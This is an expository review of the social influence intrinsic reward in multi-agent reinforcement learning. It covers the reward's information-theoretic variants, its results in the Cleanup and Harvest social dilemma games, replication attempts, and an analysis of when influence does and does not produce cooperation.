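$$c_t^k = \sum_{j \ne k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(a_t^j \mid m_{t-1}^k, z_t)\,\big\|\,p(a_t^j \mid z_t)\big).$$

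Here $m_{t-1}^k$ is the symbol that agent $k$ sent one step earlier, and the counterfactuals are the other symbols it could have sent. Because of the delay, every agent can be both an influencer and an influencee.

Jaques and colleagues expect influence through messages to be more useful to the receiver, $j$, than influence through actions. A message cannot block $j$'s path, and $j$'s action policy gets no reward for responding to it, so $j$ should learn to respond only when doing so increases its own reward. For this reason, they tried training the message policy without the environmental reward ($\alpha = 0$), which worked best in Cleanup.

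If the listener ignores every symbol, each counterfactual symbol produces the same response, and the speaker earns zero influence reward whatever it sends. The reward therefore cannot start communication unless the listener already responds at least slightly to the symbols, which an untrained network will often do by accident.

Eccles and colleagues gave the listener a bonus based on a similar measure, but theirs counts the effect of all the speaker's earlier messages, not only the latest one. They trained a separate estimate of the listener's policy to find out what the listener would do without messages. They also replaced the KL divergence with another measure of difference, which made training more stable.

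Computation grows quickly with the number of agents and symbols. With five agents and the nine symbols used in Cleanup, a full calculation for one speaker requires 36 sets of action probabilities per step, one for each combination of four listeners and nine symbols, and all five speakers together require 180. Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling a few messages from the speaker's policy and checking only nearby listeners.

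### Predicting influence with a model of other agents

In the third version, each agent has a *model of other agents* (MOA), a second set of layers that learns to predict what the others will do next. Its inputs are all the agents' latest actions and the agent's own view of the game. It learns from the actions the others then take, so the agent doesn't need access to their networks, policies or rewards.

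To compute its reward, $k$ feeds its actual action and several counterfactual ones into this model and compares the predictions for $j$'s next action. Because $k$'s action again influences $j$'s action one step later, all the agents can influence one another. They can also train independently, without a central program.

The model has to predict how $k$'s action changes the environment and how $j$ will react to the change. For example, if $k$ eats an apple, the model must predict that the apple will be gone and that $j$ may turn towards another one. How $j$ reacts depends partly on its memory and observations, which $k$ can only infer.

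Holding $k$'s own observation and memory fixed rules out common causes, because earlier events can affect $k$'s choice only through them. But the model still has to learn the correct probabilities from recorded play. Lizier and Prokopenko note that observations can replace interventions only if every relevant combination of circumstances occurs. If $k$ almost never moves in a certain situation, the model has few examples of what $j$ does afterwards. The model is therefore likely to be least reliable for these rare actions, which can also earn the largest rewards.

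Errors in the model also tend to produce a reward where there is no influence. Suppose $j$ goes right half the time whatever $k$ does, but the model puts the probability of going right at 0.6 if $k$ moves and 0.4 if $k$ stays. If $k$ moves half the time, it earns 0.02 nats per step for an effect that doesn't exist. KL divergence is never negative, so opposite errors at different steps cannot cancel out.

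Jaques and colleagues limit the problem by rewarding $k$ for influencing $j$ only when $j$ is within $k$'s field of view, where predictions are more accurate. They acknowledge that this could encourage agents to stay close together, and defend it by noting that people also seek company. However, $k$ could then increase its reward by following $j$ around without having more effect on it. Agent $k$ also receives no reward for influencing an agent it cannot see, which the basic version does reward.

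### Pointwise mutual information and Jensen–Shannon divergence

The program can compare $j$'s actual and marginal policies in other ways. *Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) uses only the action that $j$ took:

$$\mathrm{pmi}(a^k; a^j \mid z) = \ln \frac{p(a^j \mid a^k, z)}{p(a^j \mid z)}.$$

The pointwise mutual information between the two agents' actions is positive if $k$'s action made $j$'s action more likely than usual, and negative if less likely. Averaged over $j$'s possible actions, it equals the KL divergence, so its overall average is also the mutual information. It is a noisier reward than the KL divergence because it also depends on which action $j$ happens to choose.

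*Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JSD) compares two distributions $p$ and $q$ with the midpoint between them, $m = \tfrac12(p+q)$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, m).$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is symmetric and can't exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, so a single rare action can't earn a very large reward. When $p$ is $j$'s actual policy and $q$ is its marginal policy, the average JSD is no longer the mutual information between the agents' actions.

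The table applies all three measures to the earlier example, in nats.

| How often $k$ moves | $k$'s action | KL | PMI if $j$ goes right | PMI if $j$ goes left | JSD |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | moves | 0.368 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.102 |
| 50% | stays | 0.368 | −1.609 | 0.588 | 0.102 |
| 10% | moves | 1.238 | 1.609 | −2.104 | 0.292 |
| 10% | stays | 0.025 | −0.588 | 0.093 | 0.007 |

With PMI, an influencer that moves can lose more than 2 nats if $j$ happens to go left, even though the move has the same effect on $j$'s probabilities whichever way $j$ goes. JSD avoids such penalties, but its values are smaller, so it may need a larger $\beta$.

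Jaques and colleagues report that the influence reward works with any of these measures, but they don't give separate scores for each. In the basic version, their best settings used JSD for Cleanup and PMI for Harvest. The message and MOA versions used KL divergence in both games.

### Influence and empowerment

Jaques and colleagues describe their reward as a social form of *empowerment*, an older measure of how much an agent could affect what it will later observe. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, define the empowerment of a state $x$ as

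$$C(x) = \max_{p(a)} I(X'; A \mid x),$$

where $A$ is the agent's action, or a sequence of actions, and $X'$ is the state that follows. The formula considers every way the agent could distribute its choices and uses the one that gives the most mutual information. Engineers call this maximum the *channel capacity*.

Taking the maximum matters when many actions have the same effect. In one of Jung and colleagues' examples, 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent picks uniformly at random, the mutual information between its action and the outcome is less than 0.06 nats. Its empowerment is 0.69 nats, because it can choose either outcome and the mutual information is highest when it chooses each half the time.

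An agent driven by empowerment looks for states with many distinct options, whether or not it uses them. *Empowerment* (2013) notes that the action probabilities that achieve the maximum are not the ones the agent follows. In a simulated taxi task, Jung and colleagues found higher empowerment near a waiting passenger, because picking up the passenger gave the taxi another way to change its situation.

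Empowerment measures the most influence an agent could have, whereas the social influence reward depends on how the agent behaves. In the worked example, $k$'s empowerment over $j$'s next action is 0.368 nats, however $k$ behaves. Its average influence reward reaches 0.368 nats only if $k$ moves half the time, and is zero if $k$ always moves.

The two ideas also differ in what the agent tries to affect. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent the goal of controlling its own future and treats the others' actions as interference. With these selfish goals, two physically connected agents cooperated if they were about equally strong, but otherwise one dominated the other. An agent can instead maximise another agent's empowerment, which gives the other agent more options without necessarily controlling what it does.

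*Transfer empowerment* is closer to social influence, because it measures one agent's potential effect on another. *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions with the Social Intrinsic Motivation* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2022) uses it to train agents to react to what a partner does, instead of acting as if every partner will behave like the one they trained with. An earlier paper, *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020), calculates transfer empowerment separately for each pair of agents. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 with five agents to 1,225 with 50, so the paper also proposes a single measure of how all the agents' actions together affect the environment, which scales better.

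### Later counterfactual rewards

Counterfactual actions are also used in multi-agent learning to assign credit for a shared reward. COMA, an actor-critic method, compares the value of an agent's action with the average value of the actions it could have taken, holding the other agents' actions fixed. The influence reward also averages over the agent's alternatives, but it measures how the others' actions would change.

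Recent methods combine the two ideas. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares an action's direct effect with the average effect under the agent's current policy, and gives more weight to effects that change teammates' later responses and the expected return. *MAGIC* (2026) measures effects beyond the next action by using a learned model of the environment to compare teammates' predicted future states after the actual action and after a counterfactual one. It then adjusts the reward according to the team's *advantage*, an estimate of whether the outcome was better or worse than expected. The reward of Jaques and colleagues has no such adjustment. *PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) instead uses both influence and curiosity to encourage agents to explore.

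## What the influence reward achieved in social dilemma games

Jaques and colleagues tested all three versions of their reward in Cleanup and Harvest, two games in which agents collect apples from a shared supply. Ordinary reinforcement learning usually produces selfish agents, which ruin the supply in both games. A higher collective return is therefore some evidence that agents have learned to cooperate.

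### From one choice to a whole policy

In the best-known social dilemmas, two players each decide once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. Four payoffs describe such a game. Both players get $R$ if they cooperate and $P$ if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $T$ and the cooperator gets $S$. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call the game a social dilemma if

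$$R > P, \qquad R > S, \qquad 2R > T + S, \qquad \text{and either } T > R \text{ or } P > S.$$

Mutual cooperation then beats mutual defection, being exploited, and taking turns exploiting each other. The last condition gives players a reason to defect anyway, which is greed if $T > R$ and fear of a partner who defects if $P > S$.

| Game | $R$ | $P$ | $S$ | $T$ | Reason to defect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
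| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | greed |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | fear |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | both |

In a game with hundreds of steps, a single move is rarely cooperative or uncooperative by itself, so Leibo and colleagues apply these labels to whole policies. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples and can temporarily remove each other with a beam. A researcher can count how often each policy fires the beam, then label policies below one threshold cooperative and those above a higher threshold defecting. Policies from the two groups then play each other, and their average returns are the values of $R$, $P$, $S$ and $T$. The game is a sequential social dilemma if these values satisfy the inequalities. The labels depend on where the researcher sets the thresholds, and a policy between them belongs to neither group.

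### Reading a Schelling diagram

Four payoffs are not enough for a game with five agents. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, use a *Schelling diagram* instead. Its horizontal axis shows how many of the other agents cooperate, written $\ell$ here. One curve, $C(\ell)$, gives the average payoff to an agent that cooperates too, and the other, $D(\ell)$, gives the payoff to an agent that defects. With $N$ agents, a social dilemma has three properties:

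- everyone cooperating is better than everyone defecting: $C(N-1) > D(0)$;
- everyone cooperating is better than cooperating alone: $C(N-1) > C(0)$;
- defecting pays more than cooperating, $D(\ell) > C(\ell)$, when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both.

Suppose five agents can each choose whether to clean a river. Each cleaner makes ten more apples grow, which the five agents share equally, but loses the time to pick four apples. Then $C(\ell) = 2(\ell+1) - 4$ and $D(\ell) = 2\ell$.

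| Other agents that clean | Payoff for cleaning | Payoff for not cleaning |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 |

An agent always gains 2 by not cleaning, so the defectors' curve is always above the cooperators'. But both curves rise, and if all five agents follow their own interest, each gets 0 instead of 6.

Nobody can calculate these curves directly for Cleanup and Harvest, so Hughes and colleagues trained agents under rules that forced them into one group or the other. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they stopped some agents from cleaning and gave the rest a small reward for the group's success. The resulting diagrams showed that both games are social dilemmas.

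### The rules of Cleanup and Harvest

In both games, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it picks. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and each agent sees a window of 15 × 15 squares.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field while waste builds up in a river elsewhere on the map. Apples grow more slowly as the waste increases, and stop growing once it passes a certain level. Each episode starts just above that level, so no apples grow until an agent cleans the river. An agent cleaning the river cannot pick apples, and the apples it helps to grow may go to agents that stayed in the field. Economists call this a *public goods dilemma*.

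Harvest is a *commons dilemma*, in which agents have an incentive to use up a shared resource. Apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and a patch picked bare never recovers. An agent that leaves the last few apples in a patch protects the future supply, but another agent may take those apples.

Agents in both games can also fire a *fining beam*. Firing reduces the shooter's reward by 1, and any agent the beam hits loses 50. Nobody receives the fine, so a shot that hits one agent lowers the collective return by 51. The beam lets agents punish those who take too much, but stray shots from agents that are still exploring can easily lose the group more reward than it gains from apples.

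### Inequity aversion as the method to beat

Hughes and colleagues' own remedy gives agents a dislike of unequal rewards. Agent $i$ learns from

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{w_b}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(e_j - e_i, 0) - \frac{w_a}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(e_i - e_j, 0),$$

where $r_i$ is its reward from the game and $e_i$ is a running total of its rewards in which older ones gradually fade. The weight $w_b$ penalises being behind the others and $w_a$ penalises being ahead. The strongest results came from $w_b = 5$ and $w_a = 0.05$.

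The penalty for being ahead reduces what an agent gains from free-riding. It helped most in Cleanup, provided that enough agents had it. The penalty for being behind gives an agent a reason to fine whoever is taking too much. If the agent trails one of four partners by 6, it loses $\tfrac54 \times 6 = 7.5$ at every step, so giving up 1 unit of reward for a fine that wipes out the partner's lead can be worthwhile. This penalty helped more in Harvest, even when only one of the five agents had it.

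Unlike inequity aversion, the influence reward doesn't require agents to know one another's rewards. Jaques and colleagues present this as one of its main advantages.

### Three experiments

Jaques and colleagues trained five agents with separate networks, using asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), which gathers experience from many copies of the game at once. Each agent received the game as an image and had a recurrent memory. For each method, the researchers searched randomly for good *hyperparameters*, settings such as the learning rate and the weight of the influence reward. They reported results for the best settings, averaged over five runs with different random seeds.

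Each experiment compared influence with plain A3C and with an *ablation*, a version of the same agents without the influence reward:

- In the basic experiment, the ablated agents received the other agents' actions as an input, but earned nothing for influencing them.
- In the message experiment, they could send symbols, but their message policy learned only from the reward for apples.
- In the experiment with a model of other agents (MOA), they learned to predict the others' actions, but did not use the predictions to calculate a reward.

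The ablations kept the extra inputs and training tasks but removed the influence reward. Seeing the others' actions and learning to predict them both helped, but influence agents still finished with higher collective returns than the ablated agents in the basic and MOA experiments, and they were ahead for most of training in the message experiment.

The table gives the final collective returns. The figures for inequity aversion come from Hughes and colleagues' earlier experiments.

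| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain A3C | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence, messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, model of other agents | 392 | 588 |

Every version of the influence reward did better than plain A3C in both games, but a different version had the highest return in each. The MOA version was best in Cleanup, with more than four times the return of plain A3C, but it improved on plain A3C by only 21% in Harvest. Inequity aversion beat the basic and message versions in Cleanup and the MOA version in Harvest.

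The basic version worked best with three influencers in Harvest, but with one influencer and four influencees in Cleanup, where the influencees also earned a reward for being influenced. The return of 190 may therefore be partly due to influencees learning to respond in order to earn that reward, and not only to the influencer's incentive.

### The agent that moved only for apples

Jaques and colleagues examined recordings of high-scoring agents to see how influence had helped. In one Cleanup run, a single agent had the influence reward. The other agents wandered around while they waited for apples to grow, but the influencer moved only when it was going after an apple, so its movements became a binary code for whether there were apples.

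At one moment of high influence, the influencer moved towards an apple that another agent could not see, and that agent's action probabilities changed. At another, an agent had been cleaning the river and could not see whether any apples had appeared. The influencer could see the whole apple patch and turned away from it, which indicated that there were no apples, since it would otherwise have gone to get one.

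The case meets the tests for positive signalling and positive listening. The influencer's actions depended on something its partner could not observe, and high influence means the partner would have responded differently to a different action in the same situation. It also looks more like a signal than a cue, because the agents without the influence reward did not stand still while they waited. But it is a single example that the researchers chose from successful runs. They report a similar effect in Harvest but do not measure how often agents used such codes or how many extra apples they gained by using them.

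The partners received the influencer's action even when it was out of sight, so they did not rely on strictly local observation. In the experiment with a model of other agents (MOA), the policies also took the others' latest actions as inputs, so training with an MOA does not remove the dependence on non-local information. But the ablated agents had the same inputs, so the inputs alone cannot explain why influence agents earned more.

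### What the messages carried

In the message experiment, agents could choose from nine symbols in Cleanup and seven in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues measured *speaker consistency*, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely an agent's symbols match its own actions. For example, an agent would score higher if it always sent the same symbol while cleaning and never sent it at other times. Influence agents were more consistent than the ablated agents.

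Lowe and colleagues found that such matches can arise by accident when the same layers produce both actions and messages. But the ablated agents had the same kind of network, so the difference in consistency is probably due to the influence reward.

To test whether agents listened to each other, the researchers calculated the mutual information between one agent's symbol and another's next action. It was almost zero for the ablated agents. For the influence agents it was high, but only at steps where influence was at or above its average. This is partly expected, because a step counts as influential precisely when the symbol changed the listener's action probabilities.

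Influence was also rare, exceeding its average in fewer than 10% of steps. Jaques and colleagues infer that listeners attend to a symbol only when it helps them.

Agents that were influenced more often also tended to earn more themselves. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, the correlation was .67 in Cleanup and .34 in Harvest. This may be because influential messages contain useful information. Another possible explanation is that some settings train better agents, which could both earn more apples and respond more to messages. Replacing the messages in a trained team and measuring how much the listeners' returns fell would distinguish between the two explanations.

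Another limit the researchers note is that the same agents met repeatedly, so a speaker that sent unreliable symbols would gradually lose its influence. Agents that meet only once might have less reason to be reliable.

### Releasing a trapped agent

A simpler experiment tested whether the influence reward encourages the intended behaviour. One agent was trapped in a box, and the other could either open it or keep eating apples outside. Agents trained without the influence reward never opened the box. Agents trained with it opened the box in 88% of episodes, usually within the first few steps, and the influence reward rose sharply when they did.

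Opening the box greatly changes what the trapped agent can do, so the result confirms that the calculation detects a large effect. The apples outside never ran out, so the agent that opened the box gave up a little time but did not have to compete for food afterwards. The experiment therefore does not test cooperation under conflict.

### Selection, dropped runs and equality

The main experiments reported the best of many settings for each method. This favours methods with more settings to try, since one of them may score well by luck. The influence method had extra settings for the weight of the influence reward, how fast that weight increased, the number of influencers and how probabilities were compared. Jaques and colleagues partly addressed this by also plotting the five best settings for each method, with five seeds each, and the influence method kept its advantage.

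In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) used a stricter procedure in their own versions of the same games. They chose their settings on three seeds, then trained new agents with those settings on eight other seeds. A method that did well during tuning only by luck would probably do worse on the new seeds.

In Harvest, Jaques and colleagues excluded every run in which one agent failed to learn to pick apples, as Hughes and colleagues had done. Such runs can have very high collective returns, because four agents exhaust the apples more slowly than five. Excluding them removes a misleading kind of success and probably lowers the averages. The averages then describe only runs in which every agent learned to pick apples, and excluding even a few runs from a sample of five leaves little data.

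The collective return ignores how agents divide the apples, so the researchers also multiplied it by a measure of equality, $1 - G$. The *Gini coefficient* $G$ for rewards $e_1, \dots, e_N$ is

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |e_i - e_j|}{2N\sum_i e_i}.$$

If five agents get 20 apples each, $G$ is 0 and the weighted return is 100. If four get 25 each and the fifth gets none, $G$ is 0.2 and the weighted return falls to 80. If one agent gets all 100, the weighted return falls to 20. Influence agents still had the highest final scores on this measure.

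Equality matters because a group can earn a lot by sacrificing some of its members. Jaques and colleagues trained agents to maximise their own reward plus a multiple of everyone else's. With the best multiple, 0.85, collective returns rose in both games. But in Cleanup, no setting they tried gave both a collective return above 20 and a positive return for every agent. Some agents apparently cleaned for the whole episode while others ate.

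Mohamed and colleagues found the same division of labour in 2026. In Clean Up with five agents, their most productive group collected 1,530 apples per episode. Its agents benefited from one another's rewards as well as their own. Its poorest agent earned nothing, and its two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Another group, with inequity aversion based on estimated rewards, collected about 12% less but divided both the apples and the cleaning almost equally. Groups can therefore achieve high collective returns while dividing the work and rewards very differently.

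### Attempts to reproduce the advantage

The original versions of Cleanup and Harvest were not public. Vinitsky, Jaques and colleagues (2019) rebuilt them in *An Open Source Implementation of Sequential Social Dilemma Games* so that others could run their own tests.

Heemskerk, who later helped develop this code, used both games in *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2020) to test agents with and without added rewards, including the influence reward. The agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a newer actor-critic method that limits how much each update can change the policy. Heemskerk found no conclusive evidence that the added rewards made a difference, and PPO did not succeed in Harvest at all. Heemskerk did not tune the hyperparameters, so better settings might have changed either result.

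Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi (2023), in *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared the influence reward with inequity aversion and with their own method, EMuReL. An EMuReL agent estimates how much each other agent changed what it now sees. To do this, it predicts its surroundings with and without that agent's last action. It then multiplies that agent's running reward by this impact, a number between 0 and 1, before applying the inequity penalties.

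The version of ordinary inequity aversion that penalises being ahead does not penalise an agent with a running reward of 10 when its partner also has 10. If the partner's impact is 0.5, EMuReL counts the partner's reward as 5 and penalises the agent for a lead of 5. The penalty is therefore smallest towards partners with a large impact, such as those cleaning the river, and largest towards those with little impact.

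The table shows average collective returns for five agents in Cleanup and four in Harvest. Both inequity aversion and EMuReL used the penalty for being ahead.

| Method | Cleanup, with PPO | Harvest, with A3C |
|---|---:|---:|
| No added reward | 484.4 | 622.2 |
| Inequity aversion | 431.7 | 494.7 |
| Social influence | 554.2 | 475.5 |
| EMuReL | 663.2 | 685.5 |

The influence reward raised the return by 14% in Cleanup but lowered it by 24% in Harvest. When the agents learned with PPO in Harvest, all four methods did about equally well. Inequity aversion, which the influence reward was originally meant to outperform, did worse than no added reward in both games.

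Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi did not tune the hyperparameters, and the Harvest averages cover only five runs. Their test is fair to the extent that a method ought to work without careful tuning, but it can't show that a well-tuned influence reward would fail. Their agents trained without a central program or a communication channel, so the comparison probably used the MOA version. If so, the pattern resembles the original results, where the MOA version helped much more in Cleanup than in Harvest.

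Agents with no added reward earned 484 in Cleanup when trained with PPO, compared with 89 for plain A3C and 392 for the best influence agents in the original experiments. The comparison is rough because code and training time differed, but it suggests that the choice of learning algorithm can matter more than the influence reward. Some of the original gain may have come from the influence reward helping a weak learner get started.

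*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) reports a less favourable result. Its version of Cleanup has four agents on a map of only 8 × 8 squares, and they remove waste by walking onto it instead of using beams. Over five runs, the influence reward hardly improved the collective return there. It also hardly helped in Coingame, where two agents earn 1 for any coin they pick up, but an agent loses 2 when the other takes a coin of its colour.

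The paper's own method, in which agents give part of their rewards to partners that helped them, did much better in both games. Agents trained on the group's total reward did better still in Cleanup, but two of the four ended up with nothing. Jaques and colleagues saw a similar result in their experiments with collective rewards.

These later tests all concern agents that learn without a central program, so they do not check the two highest returns in the original table, the basic version's 1,073 in Harvest and the message version's 951. Those figures still depend on Jaques and colleagues' own experiments.

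### Influence in studies since 2025

Newer research often uses Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games from DeepMind that includes its own versions of Clean Up and Harvest. The README of the open-source code, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, now recommends Melting Pot as a replacement. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) calls Clean Up and Harvest standard benchmarks and uses the Melting Pot versions, which have seven agents.

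Papers in this literature cite the influence reward more often than they test against it. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) relies on the original paper's results when it includes influence among the added rewards that led to cooperation in Clean Up. Gao and Ventresca (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, list it in a comparison of methods, but the baseline in their experiments is PPO without added rewards.

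Researchers more often compare their methods with inequity aversion or *social value orientation*, which gives fixed weights to an agent's own outcome and other agents' outcomes, than with the influence reward. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) compares its method with both in Harvest. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) uses inequity aversion and a plain actor-critic method as baselines in two-agent versions of Cleanup and Harvest. Mohamed and colleagues discuss influence as another way to avoid sharing rewards but do not test it.

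Their approach gives agents that can't see each other's rewards an alternative to the influence reward. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does, then applies this model to another agent's observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place. In Clean Up, agents with these estimates produced about as much as agents that knew the true rewards. In a seven-agent version of Harvest, they did less well, although the best of them still doubled the return of plain PPO.

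In the same study, agents with inequity aversion based on true rewards ended with an average collective return of −1,935 in Harvest. Agents that were behind had a reason to fire the fining beam at those ahead, so the group nearly stopped harvesting or spent its time on fines. Hughes and colleagues, however, had found that this kind of punishment protected the apples. The effect may depend on the number of agents, the learning algorithm and the size of the penalties.

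A proper replication of the influence experiments would now take much less time. Each of Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi's experiments took between 10 and 28 days. *SocialJax* (2025), a faster set of environments, runs about 610,000 steps of Clean Up per second across 4,096 parallel copies when agents act at random, compared with about 2,700 for one copy of the original. *SocialJax* tested agents with individual and shared rewards, a centralised critic and social value orientation, but not the influence reward, which would be an obvious addition.

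The games remain difficult even for agents with far more general ability. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested language models on variants of both games, and none fully resolved either dilemma. One model reasoned that it could rely on the others to clean while it focused on harvesting. In the Harvest variant, every model except Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did about as badly as a simple greedy policy.

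## Whether influence leads to cooperation

The results in Cleanup and Harvest leave open why a reward for influence should produce cooperation at all. Jaques and colleagues suggest that it increases the mutual information between agents' actions, and that this makes their behaviour more coordinated. To reach cooperation from there, the argument needs three premises:

1. The influence reward makes agents' actions depend on one another.
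2. Agents whose actions depend on one another are coordinated.
3. Coordination raises everyone's return.

Jaques and colleagues do not claim that influence always leads to cooperation. They say the outcome may depend on the game and on the balance between influence reward and environmental reward, and that an agent may be able to influence another in an uncooperative way.

### Dependence and coordination

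The claim that the reward creates dependence has the best support, at least while the partner's behaviour stays fixed. However, the partner $j$ also learns, and if responding to the influencer $k$ lowers $j$'s return, $j$ will tend to stop responding where it can. But when $k$ stands in a narrow corridor, $j$ has to go around, however long it has trained. Harmful influence is therefore most likely to last where the partner can't ignore it.

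One agent's actions can depend on another's without the two coordinating. This can happen in the game where two agents earn 1 for pressing the same one of two buttons, if B sees A's choice before it presses.

| A | B | Mutual information | Average reward |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| picks a button at random | presses the same button | 1 bit | 1 |
| picks a button at random | presses the other button | 1 bit | 0 |
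| always presses button 1 | always presses button 1 | 0 | 1 |

Jaques and colleagues call influence "arguably necessary for coordination" and give the example of two agents handling an object together. The last row of the table is a counterexample. Agents that solve Hallway by counting towards a fixed arrival time would be another counterexample. They may need to influence each other while they settle on a convention, but they don't need to afterwards.

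The influence reward can even pull agents away from a good convention. Suppose pressing button 1 together earns 1, pressing button 2 together earns only 0.8, and B always copies A. If A presses button 1 with probability $p$ and gives both kinds of reward equal weight, its average total is

$$p + 0.8(1-p) + H(p),$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of its choice in nats. The total is highest at $p \approx 0.55$, so the team earns 0.91 on average instead of 1.

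Coordination also does not always raise every agent's return. In the pursuit game with three slow pursuers, the evader's movements depend closely on theirs, yet every capture is a loss for the evader. In Cleanup, agents trained on the group's reward coordinated so well that some of them cleaned throughout, which raised the total reward but earned those agents nothing.

### Equal influence with opposite effects

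Suppose agent $j$ has to choose between a left and a right path. Agent $k$ either opens a gate on the right path or steps into that path and blocks it, each half the time.

| $k$'s action | Probability that $j$ goes right | Influence reward | Effect on $j$'s return |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| opens the gate | 0.9 | 0.368 nats | +1 |
| blocks the path | 0.1 | 0.368 nats | −1 |

The KL divergence depends only on $j$'s action probabilities, which move equally far from 0.5 whether $k$ blocks or opens the gate. If blocking earns $k$ even slightly more apples, $k$ will learn to block more often than it opens the gate.

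If both actions earn $k$ the same number of apples, $k$'s average influence reward is highest when it chooses each one half the time, and $j$ then gains nothing on average. If $k$ always helped $j$, it would earn no influence reward, because $j$'s response would never differ from its usual behaviour.

The experiment with the trapped agent tested only whether the influence reward would lead an agent to free its partner. The game had no action for trapping a free agent, which would also change that agent's behaviour and so could earn a similar reward. An agent that looks further ahead might still prefer to keep its partner free, since a free partner has more opportunities to respond later.

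Threats can influence a partner without physical contact. In Cleanup and Harvest, a hit from the fining beam reduces the target's reward by 50. Suppose $j$ has learned that if it stays in a patch after $k$ turns to face it, $k$ fines it 10% of the time. Staying then reduces $j$'s reward by 5 on average, so $j$ does better to leave any patch where it would pick fewer than five apples. As long as $j$ leaves, $k$ doesn't have to fire. In Harvest, this threat might save a patch that $j$ would have stripped, or it might let $k$ strip the patch alone. The influence reward could be the same in either case.

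### Why messages might be different

Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages avoids this problem. Agent $j$ can ignore messages that don't help it earn more environmental reward, so $k$ can influence $j$ only by sending useful information.

The influence reward also gives the speaker a reason to be credible. Jaques and colleagues cite a result by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel that a speaker conveys less information to a listener as their interests diverge. A speaker that competes with $j$ for apples has a reason to mislead it, but if the speaker also earns reward from $j$'s responses, it has a reason to keep $j$ listening.

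The argument relies on several conditions:

- The same agents have to meet repeatedly, as they did in the experiments, so that unreliable speakers lose influence.
- The listener needs time to adapt. If the speaker changes the meaning of a symbol faster than $j$ can learn, $j$ may keep responding to the old meaning. If training has ended and $j$'s network no longer changes, $j$ may never stop responding.
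- A single lie must not be worth more than the influence it costs. Otherwise a speaker could be reliable when little is at stake and deceive its partner when a lot is.

Even then, the argument implies only that listening is better on average than ignoring the speaker. In the two-door game, B should follow A's messages if they are right more than 75% of the time, so B may follow every message even when 20% of them are false. B then earns 0.6 on average, compared with 0.5 from the safe option and 1 with an honest speaker. The false messages change B's behaviour as much as the true ones, so they can earn A the same influence reward.

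Threats are also an exception, because a credible threat is useful information. If $k$ signals that it will fire unless $j$ leaves, $j$ does better by obeying than by ignoring the signal, but it would have done even better without $k$. Information that helps the listener can also harm the group. In Harvest, a message that leads $j$ to the last apples in a patch raises $j$'s reward, but eating those apples destroys the patch.

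The correlation between being influenced and earning more reward does not establish that influence leads to cooperation. Settings differed between runs, and causation could also go the other way, because an agent that is already good at finding apples may have more use for messages. The correlation also concerns only the listener's own reward, so it can't show whether the rest of the group gained.

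### Influence on states and values

Another approach rewards an agent for changing what happens to its partner, with the change weighted by how good the result is. *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compared rewards with and without this weighting. The agents shared a team reward that was hard to find by chance.

The unweighted version is called exploration via information-theoretic influence (EITI). Agent 1 receives

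$$\log \frac{p(s_2' \mid s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2)}{p(s_2' \mid s_2, a_2)},$$

where $s_i$ and $a_i$ are agent $i$'s state and action, and $s_2'$ is agent 2's next state. This is positive if agent 1 made that next state more likely than usual. Exploration via decision-theoretic influence (EDTI) uses

$$u_2 + \gamma\left(1 - \frac{p(s_2' \mid s_2, a_2)}{p(s_2' \mid s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2)}\right)V_2(s'),$$

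where $u_2$ is agent 2's bonus for visiting unfamiliar states and $V_2(s')$ is the value to agent 2 of the resulting situation.

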